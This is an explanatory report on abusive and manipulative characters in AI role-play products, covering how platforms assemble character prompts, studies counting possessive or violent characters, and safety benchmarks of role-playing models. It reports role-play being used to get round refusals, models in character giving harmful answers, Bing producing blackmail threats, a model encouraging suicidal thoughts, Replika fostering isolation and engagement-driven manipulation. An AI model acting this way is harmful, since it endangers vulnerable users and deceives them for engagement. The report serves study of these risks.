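# Abusive and manipulative characters in AI role-play products: reported harms and the rules that apply

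## What is role-play with a language model, and how does a product create a character?

Role-play with a large language model is a conversation in which the model speaks as a character and the user usually takes a part in the same scene. The character can be a detective, a dead philosopher, an anime character or a boyfriend. Millions of people role-play this way for entertainment, some on services built mainly for it and some in ordinary chatbots and social apps. Some characters are possessive, cruel or violent towards the user, usually because somebody deliberately wrote them that way. Many users look for such characters, much as readers look for dark romance.

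In 2024, the mother of a 14-year-old who had died by suicide sued Character.AI, one of the most visited AI role-play services, in an American court, and other families later sued too. The company settled the cases in 2026 and announced its bankruptcy that October, according to *A Huge Cache of Underage Goon Fodder Is Being Auctioned Off* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). The harms a company can prevent depend a good deal on how its product creates a character, starting with the language model.

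### What the model does

A large language model is a neural network that takes the text so far, called the context, and gives a probability for each token (a word, part of a word or punctuation mark) that might come next. To produce a reply, software picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again for the next one. The probabilities come from training on an enormous amount of human writing, including novels and screenplays.

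*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, *Nature*, November 2023) gives the standard account of how a model that continues text can hold a conversation, and why the result resembles acting. A developer writes a program that alternates the model's text with the user's, and starts the context with a passage that sets the scene and describes the part the model is to play. In today's products, most of that passage is the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user normally does not see. The most plausible continuation is a reply that fits the character described, whether that is a jealous lover or a friendly, knowledgeable assistant, which on this view is also a character.

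Shanahan and colleagues think a language model playing a character is more like an improviser than an actor who has studied a script. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A chatbot says it has thought of an object, answers a user's questions and then reveals the object. If the software generates that last reply again, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits all the earlier answers. The model never chose an object at the start and only generated each reply to fit the text so far. It generates a character's replies the same way. The conversation extends or overwrites the short opening description, so a user can steer the model, knowingly or not, into a part its designers never intended. Microsoft's Bing chatbot produced threats of blackmail and declarations of love in February 2023, although the company had meant it to be helpful and polite.

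Developers try to prevent such results with further training. Human raters or a second model score a large number of replies, and the training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more probable. For example, if refusals score higher than instructions for making a weapon, the model becomes more likely to refuse requests for those instructions. The training makes harmful replies less likely but leaves the model largely able to produce them, which is one reason a model that refuses a request in ordinary conversation can comply with it in role-play.

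### From a form to a reply

In an invented example, a user creates a possessive boyfriend named Ryan on a character platform, a service where users write characters and publish them for others to talk to. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (Kieserman, Mai and colleagues, 2026), a study of 2,468 characters on Character.AI, has a category for this type of character, "unhealthy attachment". One description in that category reads "Never lets you leave the apartment."

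The same study recorded the form that Character.AI gave to creators in 2025. Only the name and the greeting were compulsory.

| Field | Limit (characters) | What the creator enters for Ryan |
|---|---|---|
| Name | 20 | Ryan |
| Tagline | 50 | Your boyfriend. He worries when you go out. |
| Description | 500 | A few sentences: 27, charming, devoted, jealous of the user's friends |
| Greeting | 4,096 | A short scene in which the user comes home late and Ryan has waited up |
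| Definition | 32,000 | Backstory and instructions: he asks where the user has been, treats an evening out as a betrayal, turns tender after a quarrel |

The company's own sample text for the greeting field described a somewhat menacing scene in which a neighbour knocks, says his power is out, and will not leave.

Kieserman and colleagues tested which of these fields reached the model by making 40 copies of one character and putting its age, 21, in only one field of each copy (the tagline, description, greeting or definition). When asked their age, 39 copies answered correctly and one refused to answer, so all four fields reached the model. In 50 further copies, they put conflicting ages in different fields. No field consistently overrode the others, and the more contradictions a character contained, the more often it gave an age that appeared nowhere in the form. A creator who writes in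 one field that Ryan is possessive, and in another that he respects the user's wishes, cannot be sure which description the character will follow.

Platforms differ on whether the model receives a character's public biography. On JanitorAI, another large character platform, it never does, according to the site's 2025 guide for creators, *The Basics*. Creators put the text that the model does receive in a separate "personality" box. Most platforms do not show that text to other users, so someone who picks Ryan from a list may know him only from a picture and a few lines of promotional text.

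When a user sends Ryan a message, software combines it with other text into one long prompt. The worked example for *Prompt Poet*, a tool Character.AI released in 2024 to build these prompts, starts with the date and the character's name, title and description. Next come the character's definition, written line by line as narration, and the user's persona, a note on the part the user is playing. Pinned messages and the conversation so far follow, and the prompt ends with the character's name and a colon. The model then continues the text, and in a script like this the most likely continuation after "Ryan:" is a line that suits Ryan. Character.AI built billions of such prompts a day, according to James Groeneveld's post on prompt design at the company.

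A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a conversation exceeds the limit, the software cuts the oldest messages but keeps the character's description. JanitorAI distinguishes "permanent" tokens, which go to the model every time, from chat messages, which eventually drop out. If the user steps out of the scene early on and asks for Ryan to be less jealous, that request is an ordinary message and will drop out of a long enough chat, while the instruction to be jealous is sent again with every turn. To make the request last, the user would have to pin it or write it into the persona.

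The model's reply then goes to the user unless a filter stops it. A filter is often a separate model that only classifies text. OpenAI's *Moderation* describes one that outside developers can use for free. This filter scores a message or reply for harmful content, and the developer decides whether to block the text, send it to a human reviewer or let it through.

### Where such characters live

Character platforms host characters written by strangers. Wei, Zhang and Tyson (2025), in *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms*, treat the public listing as the platforms' key feature because it gives each user a choice of perhaps hundreds of thousands of characters. A companion app such as Replika offers a few characters, typically just one, which the user customises and keeps for a long time. The company supplies most of that character.

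A general assistant such as ChatGPT needs no form, because a user can just ask it to be Ryan. The company's system prompt and refusal training still apply, and the character is treated like any other request. Social apps work more like the character platforms. Meta lets people create and share characters across Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, and *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a model input with the same parts as Character.AI's: a system prompt, the character's instructions and the conversation history.

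Some users role-play without a platform. SillyTavern is a free program that people run on their own computers. It stores the characters, assembles the prompt and sends it to whichever model the user has chosen. SillyTavern's *Character Design* covers both downloadable models and commercial ones from OpenAI and Anthropic. If the user chooses a commercial model, Ryan's words still come from a system that a company trained and can monitor, whereas no company sees the conversation if the user runs a downloaded model on their own machine.

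### What "unconstrained" can mean

Constraints on a character or product can come from the model's training, review of the character definition, filtering of replies, or control over who gets access. Calling a character or product "unconstrained" is vague unless it is clear which constraint is missing.

A model with strong refusal training may soften Ryan or stop playing him. Character platforms have a commercial reason to train in the opposite direction. Wei and colleagues note that many of them adapt existing models to stay in character and allow less restricted dialogue, such as sexual content, and that this can weaken the original model's safeguards. Meta trained for both safety and staying in character. Its annotators mildly challenged each character and marked every reply that broke with the description. The rate of these violations fell from 26.6% to 5.8% over the project. The team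 also counted needless refusals and a "preachy" tone as faults. It kept safety examples in the training data throughout, but a model trained to follow its instructions more closely will also follow the instructions for playing Ryan more closely.

*Review of the definition.* The company checks the character before anybody talks to it. Character.AI ran a basic keyword filter for slurs and profanity, but it was unreliable. Kieserman and colleagues found and reported a character described as a "pedophile", and it was still online several months later. Ryan's definition contains no forbidden word and would pass. Meta's system automatically rejects a new character that fails any required safety rule and sends doubtful cases to human reviewers, so Ryan's approval would depend on whether a rule covers controlling behaviour. JanitorAI clearly allows him. Its *Violence* policy page, from June 2026,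 permits psychological abuse, coercive control and manipulation in fiction, provided that the character does not glorify them or target real people. Ryan's creator would have to label him, because JanitorAI's *Dead Dove and Content Warnings* requires a specific warning for emotional abuse and the "Dead Dove" tag, which tells users that the character contains exactly what it advertises. If the creator leaves the label off, moderators add it, and they remove the character only for repeated or malicious mislabelling.

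A filter acts on the replies a model produces, whatever the character's definition contained. It works best on text that is objectionable by itself. A single question about where the user spent the evening is not, though forty such questions in a week might worry a friend. Filters can also disrupt the fiction. In their conference slides, Wei and colleagues imagine a user who tells Asuka, a sharp-tongued anime character, about feeling suicidal. Refusal training produces a stock apology that no longer sounds like Asuka, and a filter produces a notice that the content is blocked. With neither in place, the character tells the user to go ahead, which is faithful to the part but could be lethal. Wei and colleagues prefer to publish a safety rating for each character and let users choose. That suits an adult who wants Ryan and knows what he is, but does much less for a person in crisis.

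A company can restrict who can use a character without changing the character itself. The mildest restriction is a setting, available on most platforms, that hides adult characters from users who do not want to see them. A stricter one is age assurance, which means estimating or checking a user's age. Character.AI took the strictest course in October 2025, when it announced that it would bar under-18s from the platform.

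These constraints vary independently. JanitorAI gives Ryan's creator wide freedom over adult themes but forbids detailed depictions of child abuse and characters based on real victims. A general assistant may have no review of character definitions, because users don't submit any, but still refuse to play the part. Only a downloaded model without refusal training, run on a private machine, comes close to having none of the four constraints.

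### Scripted abuse and commercial manipulation

Suppose the user tells Ryan goodnight, and Ryan pleads with them to stay a little longer. Ryan's creator may have written him to cling, and the user may have picked him for it. This is scripted abuse, meaning abusive or manipulative behaviour that belongs to the character as written. Alternatively, the company may have trained or instructed the model to keep people talking or to steer them towards a subscription. This is commercial manipulation, meaning pressure on the user that serves the company by prolonging use or raising spending. It can occur in a character whom nobody wrote to be possessive, and also outside the fiction, for instance in a notification.

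The character's words may be identical in both cases. Telling the cases apart requires evidence beyond the visible text, such as the character definition, the system prompt and the aims of the training. Both cases can also occur together, since a clingy character benefits a business that earns more the longer its users stay.

Companies train for engagement. Nie and colleagues at Meta state it as their goal, and they tested successive models on real users for a week at a time. Seven of the eight models released between August 2024 and April 2025 raised engagement. The best results were gains of 8.8% in breadth, which reflects how regularly people used the characters, and 19.4% in depth, the amount of use among those who used them at all. These figures don't prove manipulation, since the training relied mostly on ratings from trained annotators, and people may come back to a character simply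 because it has become better company. But the team also selected training examples partly by predicting whether the user would write again within ten minutes, and that signal is the same whether the user is enjoying the scene or feels unable to leave Ryan on his own.

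## Which products offer abusive or manipulative characters, and how common are they?

Characters as possessive as Ryan are easy to find on the large character platforms, where users write them. In the best count, Kieserman and colleagues found jealous, controlling or obsessive attachment in 9% of a random sample of Character.AI's characters and in 18% of its most popular ones. Some companies also write their own characters, and in 2025 xAI released one that pushed users towards explicit sexual role-play.

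### Character platforms

Wei and colleagues picked 16 of the most visited character platforms for their safety tests, using traffic figures from Toolify, a directory of AI products. These were the ten largest in 2025:

| Platform | Monthly visits (millions) |
|---|---|
| Character.AI | more than 100 |
| JanitorAI | 102.8 |
| SpicyChat | 34.4 |
| PolyBuzz | 19.1 |
| LoveScape | 17.2 |
| CrushOn.AI | 16.2 |
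| Chub AI | 10.6 |
| Joyland | 6.4 |
| Talkie | 4.9 |
| GirlfriendGPT | 4.7 |

The other six had between 0.5 and 1.4 million visits each. Character.AI and JanitorAI together had at least 60% of the visits to all 16 sites, so most visits fall under the rules of those two companies.

Later estimates are higher, though they come from commercial websites and may not be comparable with Toolify's. DemandSage, which compiles business statistics, reports 194.4 million visits to Character.AI in January 2026. Plisio's *Janitor AI Explained* cites the traffic tracker Semrush for about 149 million visits to JanitorAI in March 2026, with an average session of more than 18 minutes. These figures include repeat visits, so one person who opens a site twice a day adds about 60 visits a month.

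Estimates of the number of users are rougher. DemandSage puts Character.AI at 20 million users in 2026, down from a peak of 28 million a month in mid-2024. The company's bankruptcy sale, which still needs court approval, covers 21 million user accounts, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Some of those accounts may be dormant. The sale excludes under-18 accounts, according to the company's notice, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), so none of the 21 million should belong to a known minor. In the same notice, the company promises adult users continued access to their characters and chat histories.

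Much role-play happens outside Character.AI. In the data for *Beyond Her* (2026), a study of role-play companions, Character.AI accounted for 33.1% of reported use and Chai, a similar app, for 7.9%. Another 38.6% fell under "Others", and a substantial part of that went to similar services. Companion apps took in $150 million on mobile devices in the first quarter of 2026, more than 12 times as much as in the same quarter of 2023, according to PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026).

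Many sites just let users hide adult characters, but Character.AI filters sexual replies. This kind of filter does little about characters who are cruel or controlling. In Reddit posts that Kieserman and colleagues collected, users complained that the filter blocked a kiss or a cuddle, while characters could still say degrading things about people's gender or abilities.

Character.AI offers characters whose names openly describe them as toxic or as bullies, including "Toxic Girlfriend", "Alice the Bully" and "Handsome and Toxic Boyfriend", according to *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026). The research team avoided these characters because they could have inflated the rate of harmful replies, and had its simulated users talk to two plainer ones, "Boyfriend" and "Arranged Girlfriend". Nearly half of those characters' replies were emotionally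 neutral and another 15% were caring. The results of any test of Character.AI therefore depend heavily on which characters the testers pick. The catalogue also includes therapists, trip planners and a piece of cheese, according to *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people's use of the site.

JanitorAI's written policy also allows such characters if they are labeled. Part of Chub AI is a library of "character cards", files containing a character's personality and backstory that people can download and use in a program such as SillyTavern. Chub AI's traffic therefore understates how widely its characters are used.

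### Characters that companies write

Wei and colleagues left companion apps such as Replika out of their tests, but *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) reports that Replika, Character.AI and the Chinese chatbot XiaoIce each have millions of active users. No one other than the company and the user defines a Replika character, so if the character becomes possessive, the cause is the company's design, the underlying model or the user's own choices.

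xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, put its own companions into the Grok app in 2025. One of them pushed flirtatious and sexually explicit role-play, as Knox and colleagues describe it, at a time when the iPhone version of the app reportedly carried an age rating of 12 and over. With Ryan, the creator writes the jealousy and the platform supplies the model. xAI did both jobs, so it cannot attribute the character's conduct to a user who wrote the part. The distinction between scripted abuse and commercial manipulation is also harder to draw here, because the company that wrote the script is the one that gains when people keep talking.

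In August 2025 Reuters reported on Meta's internal rules for its chatbots, which, according to a summary by Knox and colleagues, explicitly allowed "romantic or sensual" interactions with children. Meta told Reuters that it had removed those passages after the news agency asked about them. The rules are good evidence of what Meta had been prepared to accept, but measuring how often its chatbots behaved that way would require a sample of conversations.

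These products have a young audience. Knox and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate that 52% of teenagers in the United States used AI companions at least a few times a month. The estimate comes from Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that studies children's media, and covers AI companions of every kind, most of which are not abusive.

### What creators write on Character.AI

Kieserman and colleagues studied what kinds of characters people make by collecting the text of 5,761,412 characters by 337,863 creators between April and August 2025. They started from a list that Character.AI published, then gathered the other public characters on each creator's page. They took two English samples from this collection.

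The sample of popular characters combined the 1,000 with the most interactions (messages exchanged with all users) and the 1,000 with the most upvotes. Many characters were on both lists, so the sample had 1,468 characters in total. The other sample was 1,000 characters chosen at random. The median character had 28.8 million interactions in the popular sample and 796 in the random one.

Researchers then coded each character's text for the type of relationship it set up with the user and for three troubling qualities. Their agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82 (the statistic corrects for chance, and 1 is perfect agreement). They found obsessive attachment easier to recognise than unequal power.

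| What the text sets up | Popular characters | Random characters |
|---|---|---|
| Intimate relationship | 63% | 51% |
| Non-intimate relationship | 5% | 6% |
| Relationship not clearly either | 32% | 43% |
| Unequal power | 26% | 16% |
| Unhealthy attachment | 18% | 9% |
| Violence or abuse | 22% | 12% |

The last three rows overlap, so adding them up would count some characters more than once. For example, a jealous mafia boss who has kidnapped the user could be counted in all three.

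These numbers use broad definitions. "Intimate" covers an established marriage as well as a secret crush. "Unequal power" covers differences in money, status or strength, such as between a prince and a tourist, or a school bully and the classmate he has to work with. In one example, which had 25 million interactions, the K-pop singer Jungkook is a chief executive and the user is his assistant. When the user complains about the workload, he replies, "Good girls don't talk back, do they?" A character doesn't have to be cruel to fall into this category, and many ordinary romance novels would fit it too.

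Kieserman and colleagues define Ryan's category, "unhealthy attachment", as controlling or coercive behaviour, often in an intimate relationship. They identified it largely by adjectives such as "jealous", "possessive" and "manipulative". One character with 38 million interactions is clingy, obsessive, harsh to others and willing to kill for the user.

The "violence or abuse" category includes characters who slap and humiliate the user, but also an aggressive enemy soldier, a "SerialKiller Husband" and a man who is "Violent to everyone but you." It can also include characters who are victims of violence. The share of popular characters who abuse the user must therefore be lower than 22%. Kieserman and colleagues report that violence by the character towards the user was more common than the reverse, but give no separate percentage for it.

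Some of the texts describe partner abuse plainly. In one, which had 23 million interactions, a boyfriend has yelled at the user and slapped them, and the narration excuses him: "Sure, he's just like this because of his short temper". In another, much less popular text, an abusive man hates the user, who has "suddenly found a way to make him fall in love with you". The abuse is an obstacle for the user to overcome on the way to a relationship. Most of the language in the sample was not very graphic.

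Many of the characters come from existing fiction, often a video game or an anime series. At least one such character appeared in 39% of the popular texts and 57% of the random ones. The chat with one popular character from the shooter game *Call of Duty* begins with a task force that has decided to torture the user until they confess. AI companions can also take the form of non-player characters inside games, according to Knox and colleagues.

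All three troubling qualities were 1.6 to 2 times as common among popular characters as among random ones. This suggests that users like these qualities, although a character can also become popular because it is old or because the site recommends it. Interactions count messages, so a few very heavy users could also push a character up the list. The popular sample better reflects what people encounter, since a typical character in the random sample has hardly any audience.

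Kieserman and colleagues coded what creators wrote, not what the model said in conversation, so the study does not show how closely a character's behaviour follows its description. A model trained to avoid harm may play a violent character gently, and a character with an innocent description may become coercive during a chat. One Reddit user complained of a character who proposed marriage after a single compliment. Another posted a screenshot of coercive sexual behaviour, with a warning for readers who might find descriptions of sexual assault distressing.

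The samples also cover only English-language characters that were visible from the United States, and the list that Character.AI published left out some popular impersonations of real people and characters from big franchises such as *Harry Potter*. The results come from only one platform, and the share of abusive characters could well be higher on JanitorAI, which openly permits them.

Only 23% of the popular texts gave an age, and 21% of those included a character between 13 and 17, or about 5% of the whole popular sample. Character.AI accepted users from the age of 13 at the time, and many teenagers presumably wanted characters of their own age, but adults could also write teenage characters and make them flirtatious. School settings were common too, at 20% of popular characters and 14% of random ones, and Kieserman and colleagues found some texts that set up intimacy between a teacher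 and an underage pupil.

### Why people choose them

Few users find "Handsome and Toxic Boyfriend" by accident. Kieserman and colleagues also read 2,078 posts from Reddit communities of Character.AI users and found far more complaints about too little sexual content than about too much. Some users wanted to feel loved or looked after. Others wanted to explore a sexual interest, and one described showing the characters how to do BDSM "in a healthy way". Many were writing stories and valued a partner whose next line they could not predict.

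The dark plots have a long history in print. Kidnappers who fall in love with their captives are a staple of romantic fantasy, and mafia husbands are stock characters in romance novels. Wei and colleagues found that the characters did far worse than ordinary models in safety tests, but they argue that a fictional world of entirely inoffensive people would lack depth, and they do not want to eliminate every unsafe conversation.

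The Reddit posts are also limited evidence, because people who post about Character.AI are probably keener than most users, and those upset by a character may simply leave. The posts do show that some users want these characters, so a high share of possessive boyfriends does not by itself mean that the platform pushed them on anyone. But other posters complain that they chose a family scene or another innocent story and got flirtation instead, and the popularity of dark romance does not address their complaint.

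### Sexualised minors, mass shooters and eating disorders

Other characters have little to do with dark romance. Graphika, a company that analyses online networks, searched for them on Character.AI, SpicyChat, Chub AI, CrushOn.AI and JanitorAI. Its report *Character Flaws*, published in March 2025, covers characters active on 31 January that year.

The analysts identified more than 10,000 characters that creators had labelled as sexualised minors or had built for sexual role-play involving minors. Nearly all of them were on Chub AI, where the analysts found 7,140 characters in one search and around 4,000 in another. They reported just over 100 instances on the other four platforms. The true totals could be lower, because the two Chub AI counts may overlap, or higher, because a keyword search misses characters that creators haven't labelled in a recognisable way. The analysts did not talk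 to any of these characters. The concentration on one site suggests that a platform's own policy and enforcement strongly affect how many such characters it hosts.

Violent extremists were much rarer. No platform had more than 50 of them among its tens or hundreds of thousands of characters, so a user is far more likely to meet a possessive boyfriend. The extremists included the perpetrators of the school shootings at Columbine, Sandy Hook and Parkland, and six versions of Adolf Hitler. Most of the mass shooters seemed to exist for erotic role-play, with the killings as backstory. About a dozen other characters were racist caricatures of Black or Jewish people, apparently made for users to mistreat.

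Graphika gives examples of characters that promote eating disorders or self-harm, several with thousands of chats, but no total. Some act like supportive friends who claim to be starving themselves too. Others are "coaches" who insult the user to enforce a diet. One coach on Character.AI, with more than 3,000 chats, greeted an analyst by calling them useless. In early 2025, the analysts could also easily get similar language from general-purpose chatbots.

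One of the examples was a "toxic boyfriend" who encouraged the user not to eat as part of the romance. He behaves like Ryan, and much of what he says could pass for the jealousy or disapproval of an ordinary fictional character. But people in eating-disorder communities share these characters as aids to restricting their food, and the humiliation is meant to help them eat less in real life. A reader of dark romance can enjoy a cruel character without wanting to obey him, while someone who opens a chat with an eating-disorder coach chooses the abuse just as freely but wants it to change what they eat that day.

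## Why does a model in character say things it would otherwise refuse?

When a model plays Ryan, its refusal training makes a cruel or controlling reply less likely, but Ryan's definition makes the same reply more likely and often has the stronger effect. Many platforms also use models retrained for role-play, which tends to weaken refusals for all kinds of requests. The conversation can add to the effect, because every jealous line becomes part of the text that the model continues. The evidence is fairly strong for the effects of the character and the retraining, but more mixed for long chats.

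### Staying in character against refusing

Suppose the user tells Ryan they are spending the weekend with their sister. A general assistant would probably wish them a good trip. Ryan's most likely reply is a sulk or an accusation, because the text before it describes a man who treats an evening out as a betrayal.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for this difference inside three openly available models. They had each model answer 240 questions as each of 275 characters and recorded its activations, the numbers the network computes while producing each token. They averaged these into one list of numbers per character. The lists differed mainly in how closely the character resembled the ordinary assistant. Evaluators and consultants were close to it, while ghosts and bards were far away. The Assistant Axis is the direction from the role-played characters'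 average list to the assistant's.

A model's position on this axis affects its behaviour. One of the models, Qwen, normally gave its real name even when its prompt described it as a debugger. When the team pushed its activations away from the assistant end, it claimed to be Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience.

The team also gave the models a role, then asked an innocuous question followed by a harmful one. The further the first answer was from the assistant end, the more often the second answer was harmful, with a moderate correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. First answers near the assistant end were very rarely followed by harmful ones. But models playing a demon gave more harmful answers than models playing an angel, though both roles were about equally far from the assistant. Lu and colleagues conclude that leaving the assistant role makes harmful traits possible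 but not inevitable. People also use role-play deliberately to get round a model's refusals.

Even a fairly harmless character can have this effect. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) had seven models play eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat and Michael Scott, the manager in the sitcom *The Office*. At the start of a conversation, the models answered harmful requests more often when playing a character than when not. For example, one small model refused to answer a question about sniping a politician, but as Michael Scott it took "snipe" to mean exposing the politician's failings and gave advice. The models also refused harmless questions more often when in character.

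Refusal training sometimes makes a model play the character badly instead. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had 18 versions of leading models play 800 characters from fiction, and a judge model scored how faithful each performance was. The average score fell from 3.21 for moral paragons to 2.62 for villains, with most of the drop between flawed but good characters and selfish ones. The models did especially badly with deceit and hypocrisy, and often replaced scheming with open rage. In one scene, two manipulative rulers should have been probing each other for weaknesses, but Claude Opus 4.1 had them shout insults and threats.

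Yi and colleagues blame safety training for models' poor portrayals of villains. The Claude models, which they regard as strongly safety-trained, ranked tenth or lower at playing villains. But they did not compare versions of the same model with different safety training, so other differences between the models could explain the ranking. If they are right, a cautious model may play Ryan as angrier and less cunning than his creator intended, and that may not be better for the user.

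### Retraining a model for role-play

Ryan's creator can only write text for the model to read. A company can also retrain the model. This makes characters more faithful to their descriptions, according to *Beyond Her*, but it takes too much data and computing to repeat for every character users invent. A platform is therefore more likely to retrain one model and use it for all its characters. Any loss of safety from retraining would then affect trip-planning characters as well as bullying ones.

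Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of Your Po!*, trained 95 copies of a small model, Llama 3 8B, each on one character's dialogue. The average refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 98.46% to 74.78%, and it fell further for more villainous characters. *The Rise of Darkness* (2025) describes a more direct test, which raised villains' share of the training dialogue in steps from 0% to 50%. The model got steadily better at role-play, and its safety scores steadily declined.

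Even harmless training examples can weaken refusals, and Zhao and colleagues developed a way to find the risky ones. They measure how much a prompt describing the character raises the probability of an example, and how much a prompt that also tells the model to be unsafe raises it. If the unsafe prompt raises it more, they treat the example as risky and penalise the model during training for moving away from its original behaviour on that example.

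In a test with ten characters, ordinary role-play training cut the average refusal rate on three sets of harmful requests from 95.06% to 72.97%. With the new method, the rate was 87.08% and the model's role-play score was about the same. A company can therefore avoid much of this drop in refusals and still offer good characters, at least with models of this size.

### How characters on 16 platforms answered 5,000 questions

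Wei and colleagues ran the largest test of real products, presented at the security conference NDSS in 2026. They took 5,000 of the more challenging questions from SALAD-Bench, a general safety benchmark with 16 categories such as fraud, toxic content and illegal activities. On each of 16 platforms, they tested 100 popular characters and 100 random ones, asking each character 50 questions so that each group of 100 covered the full set.

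The researchers asked each question in a new chat. They asked it twice and joined the two answers, because some characters open with a fixed reply whatever the user writes. A judge model rated each combined answer from 1 to 5, with 3 or more counting as unsafe. Its verdicts matched human verdicts on 85% of a sample of 500.

The role-play platforms gave unsafe responses 65.1% of the time on average, compared with 17.7% for ten general models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The platforms' rates ranged from just under 39% for LoveScape to about 80% for Joyland, while every general model stayed below 25%. Even in the categories for false beliefs and unfair portrayals of groups, which have little to do with dark fiction, the typical platform gave unsafe responses about 60% of the time, while the general models almost never did.

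The general models had no character to play, so the gap reflects every difference between a character platform and a plain assistant. The comparison can't separate the effects of the character, retraining and the choice of underlying model.

Comparisons within each platform are more informative about the characters. The table shows how far some groups' average unsafe response rates were above or below their platform's average.

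| Character's trait | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Works as a villain, gang member or sex worker | more than +15 |
| Cruel, vain or corrupt | about +13 |
| The user's enemy | +8.2 |
| The user's illicit lover | +7.2 |
| Dislikes the user | +5.0 |
| Likes the user | −1.9 |
| The user's friend | −4.2 |
| Humble, optimistic or diplomatic | about −10 |

Male and female characters were almost equally safe. Popular characters were less safe than random ones on 13 of the 16 platforms, though the difference was statistically significant on only eight. Characters allowed to produce adult content were less safe on every platform that made the distinction, even though the researchers did not count their answers to the adult-content questions against them. The difference was significant on five platforms. Training for explicit content may have weakened other safeguards, as Wei and colleagues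 suggest, but creators may also give adult characters harsher personalities.

Ryan adores the user, so he would probably belong to a group that scored slightly safer than average. The study's main limit for this report is that it used single questions from a general safety benchmark, which do not measure abuse of the user. A character who would spend a month turning the user against their friends could pass the test if he refused requests such as explaining how to commit fraud.

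Wei and colleagues also trained a classifier, a program that sorts characters into "safer" and "less safe", using their traits, popularity and adult-content setting. Its F1 score was 0.81. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged characters that really are less safe, with recall, the share of less safe characters that the program flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A classifier scores 0.81 if, for example, it is right about 81 of every 100 characters it flags and catches 81 of every 100 it should. A real platform would probably get a lower score, because the researchers left borderline characters out of both training and testing. They counted a character as "less safe" if its unsafe response rate was more than one standard deviation above the mean and "safer" if it was below the mean, and excluded the characters in between. For individual categories of harm, the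 best scores were around 0.7 or lower. A platform could still use such a classifier to warn a creator before anyone talks to the character.

### What the conversation adds

Once Ryan has accused the user of lying and the user has apologised, another accusation is likely to continue the pattern. Lu and colleagues found that the user's latest message alone accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in a reply's position on the Assistant Axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous reply. A model therefore seems to respond mainly to what the user has just written, though that message depends on everything before it.

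In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, all three models stayed near the assistant end when the subject was coding but drifted away from it in therapy-like chats, although nobody had given them a character. In one case, Llama 3.3 70B encouraged suicidal thoughts in a distressed simulated user. Practical requests kept the models near the assistant end, while emotional confessions, requests to write in a particular voice and questions about the model's inner life moved them away. Role-play with Ryan is full of emotional messages, and it starts further from the assistant end.

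Lu and colleagues set a minimum position on the axis and moved the model's activations back whenever they fell below it. This cut harmful responses to prompts that assign a harmful character by nearly 60%, without lowering scores on tests of general ability. A character platform might not want this method, since a model held close to the assistant would probably play Ryan poorly.

A model can also do harm by being too agreeable. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, from May 2026, describes tests of Replika and Character.AI with nine simulated users. Eight had depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress disorder or an eating disorder, and the ninth was an incel, a member of a misogynistic online community. After some small talk, the users led the companion through high-risk scenarios of up to 15 turns each. GPT-5 labelled the replies as harmful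 or not, and its labels matched human labels in 86.8% of a sample of 250.

The study reports that 15.2% of Replika's 1,674 replies were harmful, although its breakdown by type of user adds up to about 14.2%. The figure for Character.AI was 35.7% of 1,586 replies. The scenarios were deliberately risky, so neither rate describes ordinary use.

About 91% of Replika's replies supported or echoed the user, and only 1.4% set a boundary. This was harmless in most conversations, but when users said they intended to do something risky, 65.8% of the replies were harmful. Replika told a depressed user who wanted to withdraw from other people, "You don't need anyone else. I'm here for you." Nobody had asked this companion to be possessive, although Ryan's creator might have written the same line for him.

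The researchers deliberately avoided Character.AI's openly toxic characters, so the study can't show what "Toxic Girlfriend" would say to someone with an eating disorder. She could be more harmful because she insults users, or less harmful in some scenarios because she agrees with them less. The scenarios also mostly tested how a companion responds to a user's own risky plans and beliefs. To measure scripted abuse, researchers would have to test characters written to be abusive and count how often they humiliate, threaten or control the user.

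### Do long chats make it worse?

*CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten general models in conversations of one, three, five and seven turns. It used 1,300 settings, each with a simulated user, a companion character suited to that user and a scenario. The settings covered 13 kinds of harmful companion behaviour, including control, manipulation and general dangers such as self-harm. The model under test received only the character's description and the chat. The simulated user was told which behaviour the test was looking for and instructed to apply pressure, so the results show how models respond to a determined user and are weak evidence about typical ones.

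A judge model marked a dialogue unsafe if the character clearly showed the harmful behaviour at any point.

| Model | Unsafe at one turn | Unsafe at seven turns |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.24% | 5.39% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.49% | 8.12% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 3.73% | 9.62% |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 2.72% | 9.86% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 2.63% | 18.45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 9.00% | 32.21% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12.02% | 38.98% |
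| GPT-4o mini | 16.93% | 49.84% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite | 23.18% | 51.06% |
| Qwen3-32B | 23.02% | 57.91% |
| **Average** | **9.80%** | **28.14%** |

At seven turns, Qwen3-32B failed more than ten times as often as GPT-5.6 Luna. But even the five models with the lowest overall failure rates failed more often when the harm worked through the relationship. They failed in 9.54% of dialogues about disregard, control, manipulation or infidelity, and in 6.37% of the others. GPT-5.6 Luna failed in 27% of the dialogues about infidelity.

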